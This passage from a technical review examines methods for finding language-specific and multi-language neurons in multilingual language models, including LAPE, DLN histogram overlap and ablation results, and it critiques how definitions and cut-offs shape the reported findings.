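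They tested five models, mainly BLOOMZ-7B, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions. In one task, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In a second, it names the capital of a country, and in a third, it answers a question about an altered fact it has been given. The table shows the average percentage of neurons of each type.

| Model and task | All-shared | Partial-shared | Specific | Non-activated |
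|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B, XNLI | 9.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 76.7 |
| BLOOMZ-7B, altered facts | 8.7 | 13.2 | 4.9 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat, XNLI | 22.4 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 55.4 |

Of the neurons active in at least one language, between 39 and 49 per cent were partial-shared. A classification into only specific and general neurons would misclassify them. Questions about capitals produced more partial-shared and specific neurons, and fewer all-shared ones, than the other tasks did.

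Because of how the groups are defined, adding languages can move neurons into the partial-shared group but not out of it. A neuron that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays partial-shared when more languages are added. An all-shared neuron becomes partial-shared when a new language fails to activate it, and a specific neuron becomes partial-shared when a new language activates it. Wang and colleagues report that the partial-shared group grew as they went from three languages to nine, and conclude that more languages encourage more sharing, but much of this growth follows from the definitions.

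They were surprised to find that almost no neuron kept the same type across all the prompts in a task, and took this as evidence against fixed language neurons. But the test is extremely strict. The capitals task has 348 prompts, and a neuron with an independent 99 per cent chance of having a given type on each prompt would have only a 3 per cent chance of having that type on all of them. The result does show that a neuron's type on one prompt is a poor guide to its response profile, but its activation rates could still be quite stable over a large body of text.

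### A separate class for language-related neurons

Zhang and colleagues return to activation rates over many tokens. Before they sort neurons into the three classes described earlier (specific, related and general), they select them with a modified form of LAPE:

score = −Σₖ p_k ln p_k − λ maxₖ r_k

Zhang and colleagues keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores. The new term lowers the scores of neurons that are very active in at least one language, and λ sets its weight. For example, a neuron with a rate of 0.9 in each of three languages scores 1.10 − 0.9λ, and a neuron with a rate of 0.5 in one language scores −0.5λ. The three-language neuron has the lower score if λ is above 2.75, whereas plain LAPE would always give the one-language neuron the lower score. They choose λ automatically to try to separate general neurons from the other two classes.

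They studied two 7B models fine-tuned for mathematics in several languages and measured activation on the models' answers to maths problems. In the main model, the nine languages other than English averaged 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones each. A related neuron counts once for each of its languages, so there are fewer distinct related neurons than these averages suggest. When they repeated the selection on a second set of maths problems, 81 per cent of the specific neurons and 92 per cent of the related ones were the same. At least within mathematics, then, the shared neurons are no less stable than the single-language ones.

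Specific and related neurons were common in the early and late layers but nearly absent in the middle, where general neurons dominated. General neurons were most numerous in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is related to the model's use of a single vocabulary to produce words in every language.

Zhang and colleagues also used the three classes to study how training changes the number of neurons in each. They trained the model to bring its reasoning in other languages closer to its reasoning in English. When they trained it on only Chinese and German, these two languages each lost an average of 37 specific neurons and gained 232 related ones. The languages not used in training changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. Accuracy also rose in these languages, and they suggest that the new related neurons contributed, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

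English has unusually low counts. It had only 46 specific and 603 related neurons in Zhang and colleagues' main model. In the lists for LLaMA-2 70B, it had 836 entries, while each of the other languages had about 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues speculate that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to it. Zhang and colleagues think that English neurons are active in nearly every language and are therefore classed as general. Either could be true, but Wu and colleagues' audit found English neurons much more easily with a different ranking, which suggests that the selection rule accounts for part of the gap.

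### Counting without a middle class

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 models in six languages, using only two classes of neurons. They define a neuron more broadly, as a row or column of any of a model's weight matrices. They assign a neuron to a language if removing it changes the model's output by at least a fixed amount on every input in that language. They call neurons assigned to all six languages "shared".

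They describe the other class, "exclusive" neurons, as unique to one language, but their formula includes every neuron that counts for a language and isn't shared by all six. A neuron shared only by French and German is therefore included in the exclusive neurons of both languages.

Their main measure divides the number of shared neurons by the average number of exclusive neurons per language. Suppose each of the six languages has 300 exclusive neurons. The ratio would be the same whether these were 1,800 different neurons that serve one language each, 900 that serve two, or 360 that serve five.

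Within each series of models, the ratio rose from one generation to the next and closely tracked performance on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that newer models have relatively more neurons that matter in all six languages. But the increase could be relative to single-language neurons or to neurons that already mattered in five languages. These possibilities imply different accounts of how models become multilingual, and only a separate count of neurons that matter in some languages but not all could distinguish them.

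### Do related languages share more neurons?

If neurons respond to properties that languages have in common, closely related languages should share more of them. Gurgurov and colleagues found this pattern when they applied LAPE to four recent models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 420 neurons for Swedish and 431 for Danish, and 290 were on both lists. Two random lists of the same lengths, drawn from the roughly 4,600 neurons that LAPE selected, would share about 40. Dutch had 363 neurons and Afrikaans 455, with 250 in common. The paper's text gives higher percentages of overlap, which don't match these totals. Romance languages also overlapped strongly with one another.

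Wang and colleagues reached the more sceptical conclusion that neuron sharing doesn't fully follow language similarity. In the upper layers of BLOOMZ, German shared about as many partial-shared neurons with Chinese as with French when the model answered questions about capitals. On XNLI, German shared more with Russian than with French.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern languages that are related to different degrees. Swedish and Danish belong to the same branch of the Indo-European family. German, French and Russian belong to three different branches of that family (Germanic, Romance and Slavic), so Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that Russian is from another family, and French is not obviously more closely related to German than Russian is. Comparing French, Spanish and Portuguese, which they also studied, would have been a better test, but they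 reported only the pairs that involve German.

German is also an awkward choice for this model because BLOOM's published list of training languages doesn't include German or Russian. Tang and colleagues left Japanese out of their BLOOM tests because the model's training data had none. BLOOMZ must have learned what German it knows from stray text, so there is little reason to expect its German neurons to reflect how German relates to other languages.

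The methods also differ. Wang and colleagues look at the last token of a prompt, where the model is about to give an answer that is the same in every language, and they count every activation above zero. LAPE uses all the tokens in ordinary text and keeps only the most selective neurons. This excludes neurons that are active almost everywhere, which could obscure the differences between pairs of languages.

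Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, took up the question in LLaMA-3-8B with 15 languages. They avoided LAPE because it looks for neurons that are active in one language and not in others, which makes it less suited to studying what languages share. Instead, they list the most frequently active neurons for each language, take those on both lists for a given pair, and measure how similar the activation frequencies are. Some of their scores, on a scale where the least similar pair (Spanish and Swahili) has 0, are:

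| Pair | Relationship | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese–Spanish | same branch (Romance) | 0.84 |
| French–Italian | same branch (Romance) | 0.73 |
| Chinese–Japanese | different families | 0.64 |
| German–French | same family, different branches | 0.55 |
| English–French | same family, different branches | 0.52 |
| Arabic–French | different families | 0.48 |
| Arabic–Hebrew | same branch (Semitic) | 0.47 |
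| German–English | same branch (Germanic) | 0.47 |
| German–Chinese | different families | 0.42 |

In this model, German is closer to French than to Chinese, unlike in BLOOMZ. The Romance languages stand out clearly, as they do in Gurgurov and colleagues' results. But Arabic is as close to French as to Hebrew, and English is closer to French than to German. Xu and colleagues attribute the unexpected cases to the mix of languages in the training data. The scores compare frequencies among shared neurons and don't count how many neurons a pair shares, so they support the other studies only indirectly. The evidence that closely related languages share neurons in the Llama models is fairly strong, but more distant kinship seems to predict little about sharing.

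### Shared script and vocabulary

Related languages often share an alphabet and many words, so a neuron that seems to respond to a language family may just respond to spelling. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but share characters, and their high similarity is the clearest sign that script matters. Gurgurov and colleagues also found very little overlap between languages in Latin script and languages in other scripts. If that holds for Polish and Russian, which are both Slavic, or for Maltese and Arabic, which are both Semitic, then being related has little effect on the overlap LAPE finds between languages with different scripts.

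However, a few shared words can't explain the LAPE results. With a threshold of 0.515, a neuron counts for a language only if it is active on more than half of that language's tokens. A neuron that detects only the word "de" would never reach that level in French or Spanish, though one that responds to Latin letters or accents in general could. Wang and colleagues' rule doesn't exclude neurons that detect a single word, because it requires a neuron to be active on only one token.

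Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, provide evidence that script only partly explains which languages share neurons. They used average precision to score how well each neuron in BLOOM-560M detected each of 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake", in English sentences and machine translations of them. For each meaning, they then correlated the neurons' scores in one language with their scores in another. The correlations were weak early in training and much stronger near the end. Languages with a common script formed clusters, with a marked divide between Latin and non-Latin scripts. But the Dravidian languages Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu were also very similar to one another, although each has its own script.

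These neurons respond to meanings, and neurons that respond to a language itself may behave differently. The Dravidian languages also have more in common than ancestry. For instance, they may have had similar amounts of training data, which might also explain the overlap between Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili mentioned earlier. A more direct test would present one language in two scripts, such as Hindi in its usual script and in Latin letters, and check which of the neurons it shares with other languages stay active.

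### How the cut-off changes the picture

The number of shared neurons found also depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. Gurgurov and colleagues report that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons. Their average counts per language in Llama-3.1-8B support this at the strictest cut-off, the lowest 1 per cent of LAPE values, but much less at the loosest, 5 per cent.

| Cut-off | Seven languages in non-Latin scripts | Fourteen languages in Latin script |
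|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1 per cent | 706 | 367 |
| Lowest 5 per cent | 2,629 | 2,604 |

In Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use, the advantage of the non-Latin group falls from 2.6 times to 1.3 times when the cut-off is loosened. The way LAPE is calculated probably explains this. A neuron for Korean alone can have an entropy near 0, so it passes the strictest cut-off. A neuron that responds equally to Danish, Swedish and Norwegian has an entropy of at least 1.10 and may pass only a looser one. With the looser cut-off, the Korean list grows from 556 neurons to 1,484 and the Danish list from 431 to 3,344. So a strict cut-off makes languages with close relatives in the inventory appear to have few neurons, because it may leave out many that they share with those relatives.

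The choice of languages has a similar effect. Tang and colleagues' seven languages include French and Spanish but not Italian. A neuron that responds equally to all three, and to no other language, would have a LAPE of 0.69 in their study. Adding Italian would raise it to 1.10, and the neuron might no longer fall in the lowest 1 per cent, even though the model is the same.

### Active neurons and useful neurons

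Ablations of shared neurons have so far given conflicting evidence on whether models use them. Wang and colleagues set each type of neuron to zero and measured accuracy on XNLI. In German, BLOOMZ scored 41.8 per cent with all its neurons and 3.5 per cent without the all-shared neurons. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 per cent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Without the partial-shared neurons, which make up a similar share of the model, it scored 40.4 per cent. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat, removing the partial-shared neurons raised the German score from 47.6 to 48.4 per cent.

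Removing the neurons classed as non-activated in BLOOMZ still lowered English accuracy from 53.8 to 36.6 per cent. Their activations were zero or negative, so the drop must come from the neurons with negative activations, which a rule based on activation above zero ignores.

Zhang and colleagues found that removing a language's specific neurons together with its related neurons, which it shares with some other languages, reduced accuracy on maths problems in that language more than removing the specific neurons alone. But for languages other than English, the combined set was on average more than four times as large as the specific set, so some extra damage is to be expected.

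The two studies also removed different kinds of neurons. A partial-shared neuron may be only faintly active on a single token, while a related neuron has a high activation rate over whole answers. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was in the right language, whereas XNLI only requires choosing one of three labels. Neurons that help a model write in Spanish or Thai could easily matter for the first task and not for the second. Neither study removed only the neurons for one set of languages, such as French and Spanish, so the results can't show whether such a group helps the model with the languages it responds to.

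## Searching over groupings of concepts and testing the result by ablation

To test whether a model uses the neurons that respond only to French and Spanish, researchers need a way to find those neurons and an ablation that changes no others. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides both. Its method, distribution-aware language neuron selection (DLN), compares the full range of a neuron's activations across languages, divides the languages into the two groups that differ most clearly, and reports the smaller group as the neuron's set of languages.

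### From activations to a set of languages

DLN records each neuron's activation at the gate on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each language, it then sorts a neuron's activations into a histogram of 400 bins, which cover the neuron's overall average plus or minus three standard deviations.

It then compares every pair of languages by their overlap coefficient, the area that their two histograms share. If p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k, the overlap between languages k and k′ is

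S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

DLN computes the overlap by adding up the smaller of the two languages' shares in each bin. Suppose there were only three bins, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for French and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for Chinese. The overlap would be 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Identical histograms have an overlap of 1. With an overlap of 0.4, someone who saw only the activation could correctly guess whether a token was French or Chinese at most 80 per cent of the time.

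The third step divides the languages into two groups. For any division, DLN finds the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. It chooses the division for which this largest overlap is smallest, and keeps the neuron if that overlap is at most a threshold τ. The researchers mostly set τ at the 1st percentile of the overlap values across all neurons, which was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two bell curves of equal width with an overlap of 0.40 have averages about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

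### Finding the best split without trying them all

There are 2^(K−1) − 1 ways to divide K languages into two groups, which is 15 for five languages, 63 for seven and 524,287 for twenty. The example below uses invented overlaps for one neuron to show how DLN avoids trying them all.

| | Chinese | Japanese | English | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
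| Japanese | 0.74 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| English | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| French | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1 |

Neither Chinese nor Japanese separates from the rest alone, because their overlap with each other is 0.74. Together they do separate, since the largest overlap between either of them and a third language is 0.31.

DLN finds this split by single-linkage clustering. It begins with each language in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that contain the most similar pair. French and Spanish merge at 0.90, English joins them at 0.81, and Chinese and Japanese merge at 0.74. The procedure stops with two groups left.

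No other split can do better. Each merge uses the largest overlap remaining between groups, so the overlap never increases from one merge to the next. In the example, all three merges use overlaps of at least 0.74. Any other split would separate two languages joined by one of these merges, so its largest overlap would also be at least 0.74. The same argument works for any number of languages, so five merges are enough for seven languages and 18 for 20.

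However, a single in-between language can block a split. Suppose we add Korean, and its overlap with both Japanese and English is 0.50. Whichever group Korean joins, it has an overlap of 0.50 with a language in the other group, so DLN discards the neuron even though Chinese and Japanese still differ from English, French and Spanish as much as before. An appendix to the paper compares single linkage with two other clustering rules, which are less sensitive to one such pair. All three give nearly the same single-language neurons. The appendix doesn't report this comparison for neurons with larger sets of languages, which in-between languages seem more likely to affect.

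### Equal activation rates, different distributions

Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed in seven languages, with a mean of 3.0 in Chinese and Japanese, a mean of 1.5 in French and four others, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in all seven. Its activation is above zero on more than 99 per cent of tokens in every language. LAPE, the entropy of these rates, is therefore close to its highest possible value, and a rule that counts languages above a threshold would classify the neuron as general. But the overlap between Chinese and French is only 0.13, and DLN assigns the neuron to Chinese and Japanese.

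The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. A neuron whose activations are close to zero might have positive activations on 69 per cent of tokens in one language and 31 per cent in another. If the activations in each language form a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, their overlap is 0.62, which is too high for DLN.

The full product in a gated block offers a practical test of the difference because activation rates there are close to one half in every language. When the researchers selected neurons by the product instead of the gate, but still ablated them at the gate, LAPE's selectivity (the ratio of damage in the intended languages to damage in others) fell from 23 to 4.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, while DLN's fell from 274 to 194. Being able to select neurons by the product is an advantage because the block passes the product on to the rest of the model.

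### Ablating one set at a time

The researchers applied DLN to Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B-Base, with the same seven languages Tang and colleagues used for LLaMA-2. In Llama, 3,626 of the 458,752 neurons passed the threshold. DLN assigned 2,972 of them to a single language and 654 (18 per cent) to two or three.

For the ablations, they used mean-patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the languages outside the neuron's set. They measured how much this raised the model's prediction error on new Wikipedia text and on FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences translated into many languages. Differences in topic between the Wikipedias therefore can't explain a result that appears on both datasets.

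The table compares DLN with Zhang and colleagues' rule for "language-related" neurons, which is based on activation rates. It shows how many neurons in Llama each method assigned to DLN's four most common multi-language sets.

| Set | Rate-based rule | DLN |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese | 407 | 232 |
| French, Spanish | 467 | 129 |
| Indonesian, Vietnamese | 268 | 26 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese | 187 | 78 |
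| Total | 1,329 | 465 |

DLN selected 2.86 times fewer neurons than the rate-based rule. Averaged over the four sets, its damage per neuron to a set's own languages was 6.85 times as high on Wikipedia and 7.12 times as high on FLORES+.

### The Chinese–Japanese neurons

The clearest result is for Chinese and Japanese. Patching the 232 neurons they share raised the prediction error on FLORES+ by 1.12 for Chinese and 0.89 for Japanese, close to the Wikipedia figures given earlier (1.24 and 0.92). A rise of 1.24 means the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by a factor of about 3.5, as a geometric average.

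Chinese depends on shared neurons more than the other languages do. Of the 403 neurons that DLN assigned to Chinese in Llama, only 27 were exclusive to Chinese. Japanese had 247 neurons of its own, and patching them raised the error on Japanese by 1.60. Shared neurons also made up 88 per cent of the Chinese total in SmolLM3 and 83 per cent in Qwen3-4B. In Aya-23-8B, patching the Chinese-only neurons raised the error on Chinese by 0.25, and patching the shared ones too brought the increase to 2.36.

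An experiment on text generation also suggests that the shared neurons matter. The researchers gave a model text in another language and tried to make it continue in Chinese by setting the first language's neurons to their average over other languages, and the Chinese neurons to their average on Chinese text. When they used only the 27 Chinese-only neurons in Llama, the model switched to Chinese in 81 per cent of cases when the text was Japanese, but in about 1 per cent or fewer when it was English, French, Spanish, Indonesian or Vietnamese. Adding the multi-language neurons raised the average over all six languages from 14 to 76 per cent in Llama, and from 20 to 95 per cent in SmolLM3.

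We would expect this if writing Chinese requires the shared neurons, because Japanese text already activates them. But there are other possible explanations. Japanese text contains Chinese characters, which could make the switch easier anyway, and the larger intervention changed many more neurons.

The researchers attribute the Chinese–Japanese set to the characters the two languages share. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which also selected neurons with LAPE, argues more generally that script matters more than grammar in multilingual models. The location of the neurons fits this explanation, since the last layers determine which token the model outputs. In Llama, the last two of 32 layers contain 39 per cent of the multi-language neurons and 22 per cent of the single-language ones. However, these figures cover all multi-language sets, not just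 the Chinese–Japanese one, and nobody has tested the Chinese–Japanese neurons on Japanese written only in kana.

A shared script is a weaker explanation for the Chinese–Japanese–Vietnamese set, since Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* reports that Vietnamese neurons in SeaLLMs3 7B overlapped moderately with those for Thai, and possibly with those for Chinese and Japanese, and suggests regional or historical ties as an explanation. But the set may also result from how DLN chooses which group to report.

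### Weak results for the other pairs

Patching the French–Spanish and Indonesian–Vietnamese sets did little damage in Llama-3.1-8B. The 129 French–Spanish neurons were only 13 per cent of the neurons assigned to French and 15 per cent of those assigned to Spanish. Patching the French-only neurons raised the error on French by 1.21, and patching the Spanish-only neurons raised it on Spanish by 1.84. Patching the French–Spanish set also had a small effect in Llama-3.1-70B.

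This is a little surprising, because Tang and colleagues found that removing the Spanish neurons from LLaMA-2 70B harmed French almost as much as removing the French ones did. The DLN experiment gives little support to the obvious explanation, that the two languages share neurons, at least for Llama-3.1. One reason may be that DLN is strict. A neuron that responds strongly to French and Spanish and moderately to English would be excluded if English overlapped too much with either of them. Such neurons could matter to both French and Spanish without appearing in any DLN set.

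In SmolLM3, by contrast, patching the small Indonesian–Vietnamese set did considerable damage. The researchers suggest that the model may rely on a few neurons for both languages because it doesn't officially support either. This is possible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the result. Testing it would require models whose training data differ only in these languages.

### Damage per neuron depends on how many neurons are selected

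The factors of 6.85 and 7.12 exaggerate the difference between the two methods. The rate-based rule assigned 268 neurons to Indonesian and Vietnamese, and DLN assigned 26. If patching either group did the same damage, DLN would score about ten times higher per neuron. A method that selects fewer neurons has an advantage in the per-neuron score whenever patching a small part of the group causes most of the damage.

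DLN's results show the effect. Loosening the threshold for SmolLM3 raised the total number of selected neurons from 3,885 to 12,444, but the average damage from ablating single-language neurons rose only from 1.47 to 1.64. If the number of single-language neurons grew in proportion to the total, the damage per neuron fell by about two thirds, although the method was the same.

If the averages pool all four sets, DLN's neurons still did about 2.4 times as much damage in total as the rate-based ones, despite being fewer. That is better evidence for DLN than the damage per neuron. A comparison with equal numbers of neurons would be better still, and the paper has one for all of DLN's sets together. Its measure is the selectivity ratio:

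Sel = Σ_A (average damage to the languages in A) / Σ_A (average damage to the languages outside A)

The sums run over all the language sets A that the researchers ablate. With equal numbers of neurons, DLN's ratio in Llama was 4 to 8 times that of LAPE, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times that of the neurons with the lowest scores under Zhang and colleagues' formula. In SmolLM3, DLN's ratio was 2.6 to 3.5 times that of the neurons chosen by Zhang and colleagues' formula. DLN therefore seems more precise than both older methods, but its lead over Zhang and colleagues' method in Llama is fairly small. The comparison also mixes single-language and multi-language neurons, so it doesn't show how much better DLN is at finding multi-language ones.

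The ratio becomes very sensitive when damage to other languages is close to zero. For the single-language neurons that both LAPE and DLN found in Llama, damage was 0.265 in the intended language and 0.001 elsewhere, which gives a ratio of about 200. An increase of 0.001 in the second figure would roughly halve the ratio. Averaging over the languages in A can also hide the fact that a set matters to only one of them. A rise of 2.16 for Japanese and none for Chinese would count the same as the rises of 1.24 and 0.92 that the researchers found on Wikipedia. The separate figures are therefore needed to show that both languages are affected.

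### The replacement value changes the result

Setting neurons to zero often does much less damage than mean-patching them. The table shows the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text when the researchers zeroed or mean-patched the single-language neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Neurons | Set to zero | Set to the average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
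| Spanish | 616 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| French | 780 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.83 | 1.60 |

The paper explains the result for English by noting that most English neurons are already close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero changes little, while replacing their values with the average for other languages moves them far from their usual value. The paper also says the two interventions have relatively similar effects in the other languages, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for Spanish and French. The Spanish neurons' values in other languages average −0.01, so the two replacements should be nearly the same for a typical Spanish neuron.

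A few unusual neurons might account for the difference. About a dozen of the Spanish neurons (2 per cent) have a negative average activation on Spanish text. If they are strongly active in other languages, mean-patching switches them on in a Spanish sentence, which could do more harm than switching off the other 600. Patching only those neurons would test this.

The researchers checked whether moving any neuron so far from its usual value would be harmful. They picked equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers and shifted them by as many standard deviations as the single-language neurons. This raised the error by only 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the neurons DLN had selected, and did no more damage in the intended language than in others. So the damage depends on which neurons are changed. The researchers did not report this control or the comparison with zeroing for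 the Chinese–Japanese set, so the rise of 1.24 for Chinese could include harm from false signals of other languages as well as the loss of a signal for Chinese.

### Large sets appear as their complements

DLN always reports the smaller of the two groups. The researchers assume that a neuron is most closely associated with the few languages that differ from the rest. But if a neuron is active in six languages and inactive in English, DLN reports it as an English neuron.

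This seems to be common. The French-only neurons in Llama have an average activation of 1.13 on French and −0.03 on other languages, as expected. The English-only neurons average 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. Most of them are negative on English text, and a SiLU gate can't go below about −0.28, so they are nearly inactive there. Many of these neurons are subset-responsive, responding to a set of six languages.

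Another generation experiment supports this reading. The researchers tried to make Llama switch from English to each of the other languages, using either the English neurons with a negative average on English or those with a positive one. The model switched to the intended language 75 per cent of the time with the negative neurons and 15 per cent with the positive ones. For switching into English, the positive neurons worked 96 per cent of the time and the negative ones 71 per cent. The paper concludes that the negative neurons form a separate circuit for leaving English. A simpler description is that they are neurons for other languages, and that raising their activation makes the model write in one of those languages.

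With seven languages, DLN cannot report a set of four or more, so it can name only 63 of the 126 possible sets. The 78 neurons assigned to Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese would get the same label whether they respond to those three languages or to English, French, Spanish and Indonesian. With ten languages, a split into five and five would have no smaller group to report. Reporting both groups with their average activations, which the histograms already contain, would easily fix these problems by showing which languages the neuron is active in.

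### More than two groups

DLN divides the languages into only two groups, even if a neuron has three levels of activation, for example high for Japanese, medium for Chinese and low for everything else. To address this concern, the researchers repeated the split within the larger group of each selected neuron. Only 50 of the 3,626 neurons (1.4 per cent) had a second split that passed the threshold. Some of these neurons separated out Chinese and Japanese first, then English.

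That check misses differences within the smaller group. Suppose Chinese and Japanese have an overlap of 0.35, neither has an overlap above 0.20 with any other language, and the other five are all alike. At a threshold of 0.40, Chinese, Japanese and the other five form three separate groups. Single linkage then merges Chinese with Japanese, because 0.35 is the largest overlap left, and reports {Chinese, Japanese}. Splitting the other five again would reveal nothing. The reported set isn't wrong, because the neuron responds differently to the pair than to the rest, but it doesn't show that the neuron also distinguishes Chinese from Japanese. The true number of neurons with three or more groups could therefore be higher than 50.

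### A percentile always selects something

Because DLN sets its threshold at a percentile, it will find "language neurons" in any model, even one whose neurons barely distinguish languages. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026), which studies how neurons respond to elements of Python, instead compares each difference in response with differences obtained from shuffled labels. For a word such as "for", the method takes a neuron's response to a real "for" loop, subtracts its average response to the word in other roles, and divides the difference by the neuron's ordinary variation. It then shuffles the labels of the two groups of prompts. The researcher reports a result only if the real difference exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

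Random variation is unlikely to explain DLN's selections in Llama. If we shuffled the language labels, two samples of 100,000 independent tokens in 400 bins would have an overlap of about 0.96 or more, far above the threshold of 0.40. Tokens from the same article aren't independent, but this would have to make an enormous difference to lower the overlap to 0.40. The selection was also almost the same with anything from 50 to 800 bins.

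The percentile is a bigger problem for comparing models. If 1 per cent of neurons are selected in each of two models, the counts can't show which model separates languages more clearly. Researchers need to compare the values of τ or fix τ at the same value for both. Wilam also runs the same prompts through an untrained network with random weights. Doing this with DLN would show how much of the separation comes from the differences in tokens between languages alone. Simulations can help with the separate question of how to control errors when testing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

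### Other methods that use groups or distributions

Few other methods search directly for the set of concepts a neuron responds to. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), for example, tests groups that the researchers chose in advance. It puts English, Dutch and Italian in one group and Japanese and Korean in another, and calculates how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the grouping explains. This can confirm that a neuron follows a language family, but it can't find a set that the researchers didn't think to test, such as Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese.

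A method can also use full distributions and still assign neurons to single concepts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) selects emotion neurons in a model that handles both images and text. One of its four scores measures how much a neuron's histogram reveals about an input's emotion, with a sign that depends on whether the neuron favours the target emotion. With seven equally common emotions, a neuron that perfectly separates one emotion from the other six would score 0.21, one that separates two from the rest would score 0.31, and one that separates three would score 0.35. Unlike average precision, this score gives shared neurons higher values, but searching for one emotion at a time would still list them under each emotion separately.

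*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds combinations of units for a concept, whereas DLN finds combinations of concepts for a unit. The paper arranges the units of a sparse autoencoder in a lattice according to the tokens that activate them, and examines the tokens that two units have in common. These shared tokens can express a concept that no single unit represents. In one case, a language model described the shared tokens as farming terms, but the single unit that best matched this description responded to everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A unit can therefore match a description fairly well and still respond to a much broader set of inputs.

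Once researchers know which concepts a unit responds to, they may want to ablate its response to one concept and keep the others. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* with components of a model's hidden state. They call these components neurons, but they are not the feed-forward neurons that DLN examines. For each concept, they calculated a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the component's average activation. To ablate a concept, they set the component to zero only when its activation fell within that concept's range.

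In GPT-2, with 14 categories of encyclopedia article, completely zeroing half of the components reduced accuracy on the target category by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. Zeroing them only within the target's range reduced accuracy by 78 and 1.5 points. Range-restricted zeroing was much less selective in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points, compared with 91 from completely zeroing 30 per cent of the components.

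The width of the ranges may be part of the reason. If two concepts have bell curves of equal width with averages two standard deviations apart, they are separate enough for DLN, but 69 per cent of one concept's activations fall within the other's range. To reduce this to 5 per cent, the averages would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations apart. The activations for a neuron's concepts can therefore be far enough apart for us to identify its set, but too close for us to remove one concept cleanly.

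## Describing one unit by several concepts

A researcher can also start from a single unit and ask which concepts describe it, without choosing a grouping in advance. The simplest way is to read the text that activates the unit most strongly, but this can miss some of the concepts.

### The "race" neuron

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, for example, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on about 566,000 image captions. In the part of the network that predicts the next word of a caption, unit 522 gives the score for "race".

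The five-word sequence in the captions that activated the unit most was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45, which suggests that the unit responds to horse racing. Poerner and colleagues then built an input by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that raises the activation. Words can't change gradually, so they gave each of the five positions a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusted those probabilities, and slowly pushed each position towards one word. The resulting input, "horsed horseback motocycles [sic] enthusiast they", had an activation of 13.32 and suggests that the unit responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing.

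They argue that a search of existing text may miss some of a unit's concepts if those concepts rarely appear together. In this case, looking further down the list of captions might also have turned up motorbikes. The optimised input is a string of words that nobody would write, and it doesn't show how much each word contributes. Testing the motorbike words without the horse words would show that.

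### Testing candidate phrases one at a time

Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) tested candidate concepts separately in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. They studied convolutional networks trained to classify or translate text. These networks apply the same small filters at every position. For each unit, they took the ten training sentences with the highest average activation and split them into phrases, words and morphemes (meaningful parts of words, such as the plural "s"). They repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and recorded the unit's activation. The three candidates with the highest activation became the unit's concepts. For one unit in a translation model, these were "what", "who" and "where", and for another they were "sure", "know" and "aware".

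To check the results, they calculated each unit's selectivity:

Sel = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (a_max − a_min)

Here μ₊ is the unit's average activation on text that contains its concepts, μ₋ is its average on training sentences that contain none of them, and the denominator is the unit's full range on the training data. Selectivity was highest for the repeated text and lowest for random sentences. The result for repeated text is partly circular, because the researchers chose the concepts because they activated the unit when repeated this way. Ordinary sentences containing the concepts are a fairer test, and they also activated the units more than random sentences did. But this test pools a unit's three concepts, so selectivity could be high even if the unit responds strongly to one concept and weakly to the other two.

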